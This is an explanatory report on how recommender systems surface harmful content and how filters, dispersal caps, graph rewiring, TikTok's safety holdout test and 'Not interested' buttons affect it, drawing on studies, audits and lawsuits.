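The harmful share of the homepage also changed over the 30 rounds. For viewers who had watched no harmful videos at the start, it rose by 2.5 percentage points without a filter and by 0.8 with downranking. For those who had started with half harmful videos, it fell by 1.7 points without a filter and by 3.1 with downranking. On Up-Next, the share fell by similar amounts with and without a filter, but downranking still lowered the average over all the rounds, for example from 1.06% to 0.80% for viewers who started with a quarter harmful videos.

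Downranking harmful videos works better than replacing them. Li and colleagues think this is because random replacements distort YouTube's estimate of the viewer's interests. A simpler possible explanation is that replacement changes only the few videos that score above the 0.8 threshold, while downranking reorders the entire list and so favours the safest-looking videos in every round, even when none exceeds the threshold.

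Replacement is weaker than downranking only at changing what YouTube recommends. It removes every video the classifier flags from the viewer's screen, whereas downranking leaves them all at the bottom. A parent who wants a child to see as few flagged videos as possible might reasonably prefer replacement.

### Did the feeds become safer?

The filters and the final score used the same classifier. If it misclassifies boxing lessons as violence, downranking pushes them down, the viewer watches other things, and YouTube recommends less boxing. Measured harm then falls even though no harmful video has disappeared from the recommendations. The classifier can also miss a harmful video with an innocent title. Downranking then moves that video up, and the final score counts it as harmless.

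The classifier's errors are a serious concern because they are as large as the quantity it measures. In testing, it caught 271 of 280 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless ones, or 7.9%. If it made false alarms at that rate on the homepage, it would flag 7.9% of the videos in a feed with no harmful ones. Applying the standard correction for labelling errors to the unfiltered 8.48% gives a true harmful share of about 0.7%. Applying it to the 7.00% with downranking gives a negative share, which is impossible.

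The false alarm rate must therefore have been lower in these feeds than in testing. On Up-Next it was below 1%, because the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the videos there. The rate on the homepage is unknown. The experiment shows that a filter in the browser can steer YouTube away from videos that its classifier flags. This probably reduces harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

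People could settle this by labelling videos from the final homepages without knowing which viewers had a filter. They would need about 5,000 videos from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 8.48% and 7.00%. A cheaper check would be to use a different classifier that analyses images and sound.

Li and colleagues also found no significant effect within any of the three categories they studied: physical harm, sexual harm, and hate and harassment. This may reflect how they measured the categories rather than contradict the overall result. They report that physical harm fell by 6 to 18 percentage points, but all harmful videos together made up only around a tenth of recommendations or less, so the figures must be shares of the harmful videos. A filter that cut all three categories by a fifth would leave those shares about the same. Physical harm also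 fell without a filter, so that fall can't explain why filtered feeds did better.

The simulated viewers were signed out of YouTube, and the simulation did not include boredom, searches or taps on "Not interested". Li and colleagues plan to repeat the work with real people.

### Filters for teenagers

Platforms can also use stricter thresholds for some viewers, and the law increasingly requires this for children. The UK regulator, Ofcom, has turned the Online Safety Act's duties into codes of practice that took effect in July 2025. Under these codes, services whose recommendations pose a significant risk to children should exclude content in the Act's first group, such as pornography, from children's feeds and make content in the second group, such as bullying, less prominent.

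A filter that protects children has to detect more than rule violations. YouTube told Ofcom that its classifiers look for violating videos and comments, and that it enforces extra policies on content that endangers children's well-being. But much of what can hurt a 13-year-old breaks no rule for adults, and Meta's existing tools missed nearly all the sensitive posts in the company's study of teenagers. A platform also has to know which users are children, because a 13-year-old who has claimed to be 20 gets the adult feed.

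Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. It enrols all teenagers automatically, makes their accounts private, and applies the strictest setting of its Sensitive Content Control, which limits what the app recommends. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025, tested these protections. The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, set up test accounts posing as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers. They tried 47 of the 53 safety tools that Meta listed, once when the accounts were new and again after two weeks. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available, while nine worked with limitations and only eight worked as advertised. The Sensitive Content Control was among the failures.

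Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content. The audit can't rule out the second claim, because it tested whether each tool worked as promised and didn't measure how much sensitive content teenagers saw. Its 64% failure rate also counts a discontinued reminder to take a break the same as the filter on recommendations. Still, Meta had listed the tools itself and could publish the figures behind its reply. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a later test of 86 features on the four platforms, which found more than half broken, buried or missing.

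### Eating disorder videos on YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) measured recommendations directly, which makes its work more useful for judging a filter. In 2024 it simulated the YouTube account of a 13-year-old American girl looking for eating disorder content. Of 1,000 recommendations, 344 were for harmful eating disorder videos, according to CBS News. CCDH's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) found that almost two thirds of the recommendations were for videos about eating disorders or weight loss, and that YouTube failed to act on 81% of the harmful videos. In a smaller EU test, described in CCDH's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025), 33 of 100 recommendations were harmful, and YouTube took no action on 22 of 28 videos that the researchers reported.

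YouTube had already changed its policy by then. In *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content*, it promised to ban more of this material, put age restrictions on some videos and show links to crisis services under others. It pointed out that a video about recovery can make one viewer feel less alone and be triggering for another. A filter based only on a video's content will therefore withhold some videos from viewers they would help and show some to viewers they would harm.

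In July 2026 CCDH published a follow-up, *Up Next*, based on simulated 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU. The harmful share had fallen to one in nine. Gutelle (2026) reports in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* that searches for terms such as "ed inspo" now bring up links to crisis services. But YouTube still recommended some videos that promoted extreme calorie restriction, and dozens of harmful videos lacked the links. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the fall showed that YouTube could make its recommendations safer. YouTube replied that users' safety is its "top priority", according to Howse (2026) in *YouTube calls safety 'top priority' after study into child eating-disorder content*.

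A fall from 34% to 11% is too large to be sampling error if the recommendations were roughly independent. CCDH also campaigns against the platforms and has little reason to exaggerate their progress, which makes the fall more believable. But the two tests covered different countries, and the videos available on YouTube had changed, so better filtering may not account for the whole drop.

It is even harder to tell whether regulation caused the improvement. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) describes the report as a check on whether protection had improved as the EU and the UK enforced their new laws. The US has no equivalent national law. A larger improvement for the British and European accounts than for the American ones would suggest that regulation was the cause. An equal improvement would be ambiguous, because YouTube may have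 changed its system everywhere to satisfy European regulators.

One in nine is still a high rate, although it applies to girls who search for this material, not to teenagers in general. Filtering is hardest for these users because their searches and long views lead the ranker to recommend more of it.

A December 2026 test of TikTok shows the same difficulty. CCDH (now the Center for Countering Digital Harm) ran six accounts for 13-year-old boys that paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building. Faisal (2026), in a news story for the technology site Paktechstan, reports that the researchers analysed 6,781 recommended posts from two hours of scrolling. By the second hour, one in four posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to CCDH's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

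That is hundreds of times the violation rates that Meta and YouTube publish for all their users. Part of the gap comes from the accounts' behaviour, and part may come from CCDH reading TikTok's rules more strictly than TikTok's reviewers do. CCDH also found that the accounts got 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations after the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean a rise from 1 video to 19 or from 20 to 380.

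## Limiting repeated exposure to similar content

A classifier scores each video separately, so a feed can be harmful as a whole even if every video in it passes the filter. Suppose a teenager watches 40 videos in an evening and 30 of them are about loneliness. Each one is within the rules and might comfort her on its own, but watching all 30 may leave her feeling worse. A stricter filter is a poor remedy for this cumulative harm because it would also remove the videos for people who see one a week.

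TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) describes some content as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", such as videos about extreme dieting or fitness, sadness and breakups. Clusters can form quickly. Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* cites tests in which, within minutes, more than half of the For You feed was about mental health struggles.

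How much harm the clustering itself does is less certain. TikTok mentions conversations with experts in medicine and clinical psychology but cites no study, and Meta's research on teenagers could not establish whether the posts or the unhappiness came first. The choice of remedy depends on the answer, because spacing out sad videos without showing fewer of them helps only if the tenth in a row does more harm than the first. If each does the same small amount of harm wherever it appears, only reducing the total helps.

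### Caps and spacing

Dispersal rules limit how much similar content a feed contains. A cap limits a topic's share of the feed, and a spacing rule sets a minimum gap between similar items. By December 2021, TikTok had a spacing rule that never allowed it to recommend two videos in a row with the same creator or sound. That month, it said it was testing ways to do something similar for topics.

The software can apply such a rule when it re-ranks the list. Suppose no four consecutive videos may include more than one sad one. The software fills the feed from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring video that the rule allows:

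| Place in feed | Ranker's order | Order with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sad, 0.90 | Sad, 0.90 |
| 2 | Sad, 0.88 | Other, 0.80 |
| 3 | Sad, 0.85 | Other, 0.70 |
| 4 | Other, 0.80 | Other, 0.66 |
| 5 | Sad, 0.78 | Sad, 0.88 |
| 6 | Other, 0.70 | Other, 0.60 |
| 7 | Sad, 0.68 | Other, 0.55 |
| 8 | Other, 0.66 | Other, 0.50 |
| Total score | 6.25 | 5.59 |

The number of sad videos falls from five to two, and the total score falls by 11%. The rule also limits feedback loops. In the toy loop described earlier, a 25% cap would keep harmful items to at most a quarter of the feed, however engaging they were.

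The rule depends on accurate labels, though. If the classifier misses the sad videos that scored 0.88 and 0.85, the software treats them as "other" and ranks them second and third, so the feed has four sad videos instead of two.

The effect of a cap also depends on how topics are defined. If sadness, loneliness, breakups and weight loss count as four topics, a feed can rotate through them, show nothing else, and still follow the rule. Counting them as one topic avoids this, but it also reduces the number of videos about recovery, which some viewers rely on. A cap on the share of sad videos doesn't limit the total either, so a person who watches 500 videos a day could still see 125 sad ones under a 25% cap.

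### Replacing a few links

Some sites show a list of recommended videos with each video. A company that runs such a site can try to find and replace the few recommendations that keep viewers among harmful videos. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, treat the site as a graph, with videos as points and recommendations as links. A simulated viewer follows links at random, choosing those near the top of each list more often. A harmful video's "segregation" score is the average number of steps the viewer takes to get from that video to a neutral one.

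Suppose A and B are harmful videos, and each leads to the other 90% of the time and to a cookery video 10% of the time. Both score 10, since a viewer has a 10% chance of reaching a neutral video at each step. Replacing A's link to B with a link to a gardening video lowers A's score to 1, because both of A's links now lead to neutral videos, and lowers B's score to 1.9.

Fabbri and colleagues look for a fixed number of such swaps that will lower the worst score on the site as much as possible. Every list must also keep an nDCG of at least 0.9 compared with the original, so that the recommendations stay relevant. They prove that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough on large graphs in every case. They therefore use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best single swap and then looks for the next:

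1. For each harmful video, find the most relevant neutral video that isn't already on its list.
2. List every swap of a harmful recommendation for that neutral video that keeps the list relevant enough.
3. Calculate how far each swap would lower the worst score, and make the best one.
4. Update the scores and repeat.

The calculation in the third step is quick because a swap changes the scores in a simple way. If *u* is the video whose list changes and *v* is the harmful video taken off it, the score of a harmful video *h* falls by

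*f*(*h*,*u*) × *z*(*v*) / (1/*p* + *f*(*v*,*u*))

Here *z*(*v*) is the score of *v*, *p* is the chance that a viewer at *u* moves to *v*, and *f*(*h*,*u*) is the average number of times a viewer who starts at *h* visits *u* before reaching a neutral video. In the example, A's score falls by 5.26 × 10 / (1.11 + 4.74), or 9. A swap helps most when many viewers pass through *u* and the link it replaces leads deep into the harmful cluster.

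Fabbri and colleagues tested this on graphs of up to 105,143 YouTube videos. With five recommendations per video, ten swaps cut the worst score by over 40%. With ten recommendations per video, 50 swaps cut it by nearly 80%.

The worst scores were so high to begin with that they remained high after these cuts. With ten recommendations per video, the video with the worst score started at about 719 steps, so an 80% cut leaves about 144. If the chance of reaching a neutral video is the same at every step, a viewer who starts there and watches 50 videos has a 7% chance of reaching one before the swaps and 29% afterwards. Most harmful videos started with much lower scores, which generally fell too.

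The score also does not depend on what happens after the viewer reaches a neutral video. Suppose the gardening and cookery videos both lead straight back to A. A still has the lowest possible score, 1, although half of what the viewer watches is harmful. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, make this criticism and propose a different objective. They give each video a harm value from 0 to 1 and assume a fixed chance that the viewer quits after each one. A starting point's exposure is the total harm a viewer can expect to see before quitting. If the viewer has a 10% chance of quitting after each video, she watches ten on average, and her exposure from A is 5.3. If the neutral videos led only to other neutral videos, her exposure would be 1.

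Gamine is a greedy algorithm that tries to minimise total exposure to harmful content, summed over all starting points. It favours swaps where viewers often follow the link and the new video leads to much less harm than the old one. On a graph of 40,415 YouTube videos, 100 swaps (about one link in 2,000) halved total exposure while every recommendation list kept an nDCG of at least 0.95.

A few swaps can have a large effect because simulated viewers keep passing through the same popular videos. Changing the recommendation lists of the most visited videos worked almost as well as Gamine, while starting from the videos that led to the most harm worked poorly. Each swap achieved much less on a collection of news articles. Fabbri and colleagues had cut the worst score on similar news data by at least 60% with 20 swaps, but a few swaps can fix the worst trap on a site without much reducing the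 harm readers see overall.

When Coupette and colleagues ran both algorithms with strict relevance limits, Gamine did better even on the scores that the older algorithm was designed to lower. The older algorithm made no progress when anti-feminist videos also counted as harmful.

Coupette and colleagues thus dealt with one limitation that Fabbri and colleagues had acknowledged, the division of all videos into harmful and neutral. Another remains, since both methods assume a fixed graph. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found, using bots, that YouTube's sidebar adapts quickly to each viewer, so a replaced link might soon return. The reductions also apply only to simulated viewers who do nothing but follow recommendations. Real viewers also arrive through links from other sites, which these swaps would not affect.

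### TikTok's control group

TikTok tested a dispersal safeguard on real users. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential company document about the test. The document had emerged in litigation and is under a court seal. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the company changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people including minors, on the old version for up to a year. Instagram similarly used a holdout group to evaluate its well-being changes.

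TikTok used the control group to balance safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU (daily active users) and core metrics", according to the document quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). TikTok had announced in December 2021 that it was "testing" ways to avoid clusters, but did not mention that millions of people might go without the protection for months.

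One of them was a 16-year-old boy whom TikTok randomly assigned to the control group on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. In March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. It found that 73% had sad or troubled themes but followed its rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

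The reviewers advised TikTok to keep such control groups below 1% of users and to end the tests after seven days. Even 1%, they noted, would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that the company has since refined its testing. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for families who had lost someone and said the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team said the control group was too large and should have excluded minors. TikTok did not respond directly to those points.

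The boy's account can't show whether the safeguard works, because nobody knows what he would have seen with it. Sad videos might have made up 70% of his feed, or 10%. Even if the safeguard had worked like the one-in-four rule in the earlier example, he could have seen about 135 sad videos a day. The roughly 750 videos that broke the rules point to a failure of moderation instead, because TikTok should have removed them for everyone, whichever group they were in.

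TikTok could answer the question with its experiment, since it assigned people at random and could compare how often feeds filled up with sad videos in each group. It has not published the results. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok to provide them by 1 September, along with any risk assessment made beforehand and an explanation for including minors. The day after the deadline, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was demanding answers.

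Either result would be awkward for TikTok. If the two groups' feeds were similar, the control group lost little, but the protection TikTok had announced was weak. If the feeds differed a lot, TikTok withheld an effective safeguard from 15 million people.

### The lawsuits

The boy's parents sued TikTok in 2023. A New York trial judge dismissed the case in April 2025 under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *TikTok Defeats Lawsuit Over User's Suicide* quotes the ruling. The parents said they were suing over TikTok's design, but the judge concluded that every claim rested on how TikTok publishes other people's videos. Their appeal is pending.

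Other courts have been more receptive to claims about design. Later in 2025, another New York judge let claims against TikTok and Meta over a different teenager's death go ahead, according to Pospis Law's *Section 230 Did Not Bar Claims Against TikTok & Meta* (2025). Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court allowed a large group of lawsuits to proceed, holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued.

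In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed all the claims by victims of a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, who argued that social media had radicalised the gunman. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points to a footnote that limits part of the ruling to cases where a platform's features allegedly harmed the attacker rather than directly harming the plaintiffs. One judge in the majority wrote that she had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could allege a sufficient connection between a platform's design and harm to young users' mental health. This leaves room for the parents' argument that TikTok harmed their son directly, but it doesn't settle whether Section 230 blocks their case.

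Thousands of similar cases are pending, and many of those chosen for early trials have settled. TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay Alabama at least $100 million (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*). Settlements compensate some families and states but set no precedent, and they can keep internal documents out of open court, so the results of the dispersal test could stay secret.

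The Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. A committee advanced it in August 2026, but it is unlikely to pass this session, according to The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

### When a company may withhold a safeguard

There is a good argument for testing safety features on some users first, because a safeguard can fail or backfire, and without a comparison group the company may never find out. A dispersal rule might remove videos that help people cope, or replace sad videos with something worse. Medical researchers accept placebo groups for similar reasons, when experts don't know whether a treatment works and patients have agreed to take part. TikTok's users had not agreed to this test, which makes the other conditions more important.

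It is unclear how much TikTok doubted the safeguard before testing it. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* calls it odd that the company gave the change to 90% of users at once, since companies often try new features on a small group first. This suggests that TikTok already expected the safeguard to be an improvement. The article also raises the question of whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had reduced daily use. This is the hardest question for the company, because testing how much a safeguard reduces engagement matters only if the result could change what the company does.

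The purpose of a test also affects how many people it needs. If 1% of users get a feed dominated by sad videos and a safeguard halves that figure, a company needs only about 4,700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engagement effects are usually much smaller. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, detecting a drop of 0.1 percentage points takes a control group of about 1.9 million. A control group of 15 million therefore makes more sense for measuring small changes in use than for testing whether the safeguard protects people.

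The reviewers' limits would have greatly reduced the time people spent without the safeguard. Keeping 1.8 million people on the old version for a week means 12.6 million days of use without it, compared with up to 5.5 billion for 15 million people over a year. If the boy's assignment had ended after seven days, he would have had the safeguard throughout the two weeks that TikTok later reviewed. A week may be too short to detect slow effects on mood, but it should be long enough to see whether feeds fill up with one topic. When Jamie and colleagues ran simulated accounts on TikTok, the feeds of the engaged accounts diverged from the others within days.

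Excluding minors from the test is a problem because teenagers are among the people the safeguard is meant to protect, and results from adults may not apply to them. The company could instead include them and switch the safeguard on as soon as a feed passes a danger level, such as half of a day's videos on sad themes. It could still count how many people in each group reach that level, so it would lose little information, and nobody would stay above it for weeks. This would require the company to monitor the control group during the test, whereas TikTok reviewed the boy's account more than a year after he died.

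A company can also give everyone some protection and vary its strength, for example by capping sad videos at 10% of the feed for a random half of users and at 25% for the other half. This would show whether the stricter cap works better than the looser one. To learn whether the looser cap is better than none, the company would still need a group without a cap, and it could start with a few thousand adults who had agreed to take part.

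## What happens when users say they do not want an item

A cap on sad videos is the same for every viewer, so a user who wants none has to say so, usually by tapping a button such as "Not interested". The tap may block one video, one creator or a whole topic, and the button's name doesn't always make clear which.

### From tap to recommendation

YouTube users can open the menu beside a video on the homepage and select "Not interested". They can then select "Tell us why" and answer either that they have already watched the video or that they don't like it. A separate button, "Don't recommend channel", applies to creators. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, the feedback is saved in the user's Google account activity records, where the user can delete it. Users can only delete all of it at once, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube explains how you can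 influence your recommended page*, and they can't block a topic or a keyword.

Companies differ in how much they promise users who say they do not want an item. YouTube says only that "Not interested" taps help "inform what to avoid recommending in the future". TikTok (2025) makes a stronger promise, that people who select "not interested" on a video, topic or trend "won't be shown similar content".

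When a user taps to say she does not want a video, the company can use that tap at several points in its system. A filter can remove the video, or everything by its creator, from the videos considered for her. This works immediately but leaves similar videos by other creators. The company can also add the tap to the history from which its models predict what she wants, or train the models on it as an example of a bad recommendation. The ranker can also subtract points from videos it predicts she would reject this way, as Instagram's does.

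X's ranker also lowers a post's score for predicted negative feedback, and the penalties are large. Social Media Today lists the ranker's 2026 weights as −234 for a predicted report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. A post with a 1% predicted chance of a "not interested" tap loses 0.43 points. If the weight of 5.0 for a reply is on the same scale, the post's predicted chance of a reply would have to be 8.6 percentage points higher to offset that. Twitter's 2023 formula also weighted negative feedback heavily. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because it lets people improve their feeds with a little effort, but would have preferred more explicit controls.

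### Training a model on what not to recommend

Retrieval models mostly learn from what users liked or watched, so later stages have to handle dislikes. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes a retrieval model at Google that also learns from dislikes. The team tested it on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube.

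Like Instagram's retrieval networks, the model represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, here *s* and *v*. It gives each item a probability of being the one to recommend:

*p* = exp(*s* · *v*) / (sum of exp(*s* · *v*) over all items)

The product *s* · *v* is larger when the two lists point in similar directions. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For an item the user liked, the usual loss is −log *p*, which falls as *p* rises. For an item she disliked or skipped, Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss, −log(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* falls. The total is

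loss = sum over liked items of *r* × (−log *p*) + sum over rejected items of *w* × (−log(1 − *p*))

Engineers choose the weights *r* and *w*, for example to make a dislike count for more than a skip. With *w* at 1, a disliked video adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability *p* of 0.5, but only 0.01 if *p* is 0.01. Training therefore mainly corrects the model on unwanted videos it was likely to recommend. It can lower *p* by moving the user's numbers away from the video's, which also makes similar videos less likely to be recommended.

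Keeping −log *p* and giving disliked items a negative weight is simpler than using −log(1 − *p*), but it can make training unstable. As *p* approaches zero, log *p* falls without limit, and its slope is 1/*p*. At a probability of one in a million, which is ordinary in a huge catalogue, that slope is a million, while the slope of −log(1 − *p*) is about 1.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using dislikes. They measured how often real users disliked a video on the homepage. They also ran 2,000 simulations in which a user watched 49 recommended items, then watched the 50th for a long time and either disliked it or did not. They isolated the effect of the dislike by comparing the next recommendations in the two cases.

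| How the model used dislikes | Change in real users' dislike rate | Fall in similar recommendations after a simulated dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Removed disliked videos from the user's history | −0.84% | not reported |
| Marked them in the history | −0.34% (could be chance) | 22.7% |
| Marked them and trained on them | −2.44% | 60.8% |

The simulated effect is about 25 times as large as the real one. The simulation measured a single retrieval model immediately after a dislike, whereas real users see recommendations that other stages have filtered, and those stages were already responding to dislikes. The real dislike rate also includes dislikes of videos unlike anything the user had rejected before. Repeated dislikes of the same creator are a closer measure of whether the button does its job. They fell by 9.6%, which is a worthwhile gain from changing one model, though about 90% of them still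 happened.

Training on skips raised the company's measure of enjoyment by 0.40% and the number of people using the platform for at least an hour a day by 0.61%. The second increase could mean that people liked what they saw or, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, that the feed had become harder to leave.

### Learning from likes and dislikes separately

Some models process positive and negative feedback separately so that one doesn't outweigh the other. *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach with data from the Chinese shop JD.com, where negative feedback far outnumbered positive feedback. SiReN, a later model, builds one network of users and the items they liked and another of users and the items they rejected, then learns a separate list of numbers from each.

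Users of Kuaishou, a short-video app, flag few videos as unwanted. De Toni and colleagues tested two models that use these flags, SiReN and the newer SIGFormer, against two that ignore them. They had to replace more of the recommendations from SiReN and SIGFormer to reach the same reduction in unwanted videos. They suspect there were too few flags for the models to learn from.

Kuaishou has tried to infer what users do not want from implicit signals such as very short views. In *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), adding a component that combined positive and negative feedback cut taps on "reduce similar videos" by 0.251% and the number of people who used the function by 0.049%. Both changes are improvements, but few users would notice them.

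A tap also doesn't include a reason unless the app asks for one. Somebody who rejects a running video may be injured, dislike the presenter or have seen it already, and hiding all running videos suits only the injured person. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers the reason. After it was deployed on a video platform, average watch time rose by 6.2% and quick skips fell by 9.4%. Neither measure shows whether people received fewer videos they objected to.

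### How few videos people flag

The figures for Kuaishou come from KuaiRand, a public dataset covering about 27,000 of its users from 8 April to 8 May 2022. De Toni and colleagues found that only about 29% of them flagged anything in that month. They then studied the 7,601 users who remained after further filtering:

| Share of watched videos that the user flagged | Users | Share of these users |
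|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 4,569 | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 1,909 | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 827 | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 296 | 3.9% |

Of the people who flagged anything, 96% flagged fewer than one video in 100. Among all users, about one in 90 flagged more than that.

The median user in the group watched 4,623 videos in a month. If she flagged fewer than one in 1,000, Kuaishou got at most four flags from her. At the average rate, she would also have swiped past about 970 videos without watching them. Those swipes are hard to interpret because watch times look similar for flagged and unflagged videos, with peaks near zero and at full length.

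Flagging a video on Kuaishou takes several taps, which probably discourages people from doing it. A low flag rate therefore doesn't mean people were happy with the 99% of videos they didn't flag.

Kuaishou also showed about 8% of the users in the group a video they had already flagged, and most of those users flagged such a video again. These cases made up only about one in 1,000 of the repeated videos, but they are the easiest failure to prevent, because the company only has to check each list against the videos the user has flagged. De Toni and colleagues also use the flags to set a limit on the unwanted share of a list.

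### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

In 2022, Mozilla concluded that YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos have little effect. A University of Michigan team tested the same buttons that August and found that one of them removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage.

In Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that, for most of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to different versions. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested" tap, a "Don't recommend channel" tap, an instruction to remove the video from the person's watch history or, in a control group, nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos in just under seven months, about five each.

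Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted the pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their answers classified the rest. In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad, or about 23 similar videos in the 1,000 recommendations after a rejection.

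In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had simulated accounts each watch 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. Each account then repeated one action 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. Accounts that used "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" refreshed the homepage, looked for a video from a list of channels on the topic, and tapped the button if they found one. The researchers ran five accounts for each combination of topic and action, and recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

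| Action | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | −88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | −49% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% for watched videos, −30% for recommended ones |
| Watch neutral news instead | not tested | −38% |
| Nothing | 0% (control group) | +32% |

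Much of the gap comes from how often people and accounts used the buttons. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, over months, while Liu and colleagues' accounts tried up to 40 times within a few hours to reject videos on a single topic.

The accounts also had very little viewing history to overcome. An account that watched 40 videos and then deleted all 40 from its history had erased its entire record, which someone with years of viewing is unlikely to do one video at a time. Real people also keep watching, and Mozilla accepts that some of its volunteers may have watched similar videos after rejecting one, which would have given YouTube a reason to recommend more.

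Users' actions also have less effect in the sidebar beside a playing video than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any action on sidebar recommendations. The 88% applies only to the homepage, while Mozilla counted recommendations in both places. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* also found the buttons less effective in the sidebar. YouTube explains that the video a user is watching is the main signal for what to play next, so tapping the buttons will not keep a topic out of the sidebar while they are watching a video about it.

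It is less likely that the buttons simply take time to work. Mozilla's volunteers got fewer bad recommendations as the weeks passed, but so did the control group, and the buttons' effect didn't change significantly over time.

None of this fully explains why "Not interested" came first in one test and last in the other. In Liu and colleagues' data, after an account had used "Don't recommend channel" repeatedly, the blocked channels made up at most 2% of its homepage, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16–24%. After repeated use of "Not interested", those other channels made up at most 10%. Perhaps blocking a channel takes effect with one tap, while "Not interested" is weak evidence that builds up over many taps. Mozilla's results fit this explanation only partly, because "Don't recommend channel" also did best at preventing similar videos from other channels. Researchers could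 test the explanation with simulated accounts that tap "Not interested" once, five times and 20 times.

The 88% is also an average of percentages that were each calculated from only about 50 recommendations to five accounts. "Not interested" reduced political-left recommendations from 28% of the homepage to 10%, a fall of 64%, and removed all alt-right recommendations.

Mozilla's figure probably better shows what one tap does for an ordinary user, while Liu and colleagues' figure better shows what a determined user can achieve on the homepage. Even the clearest instruction, "Don't recommend channel", didn't always work for Mozilla's volunteers. After they used it, the rejected channel's share of later recommendations fell from 0.4% to 0.1%, when people would expect zero. Mozilla thinks some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, but doubts that this explains every case.

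YouTube rejected Mozilla's conclusions. Its spokeswoman said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. This is a reasonable objection to some of Mozilla's examples. A person who rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau got one from the same show about transgender people, and may have objected only to the first. It is a poor defence for recommending a video about the transport of dead soldiers to someone who had rejected live webcam footage of the war in Ukraine, because seeing fewer corpses does not narrow anyone's political views.

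### Sliders, resets and typed requests

Newer controls let people set preferences before they see an unwanted item. In June 2025, TikTok announced Manage Topics, which has sliders for seeing more or less of a subject. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed* describes about a dozen broad topics, such as pets, and food and drink. TikTok says the sliders won't remove a topic completely. They would also be little help to someone who wants recipes without diet advice.

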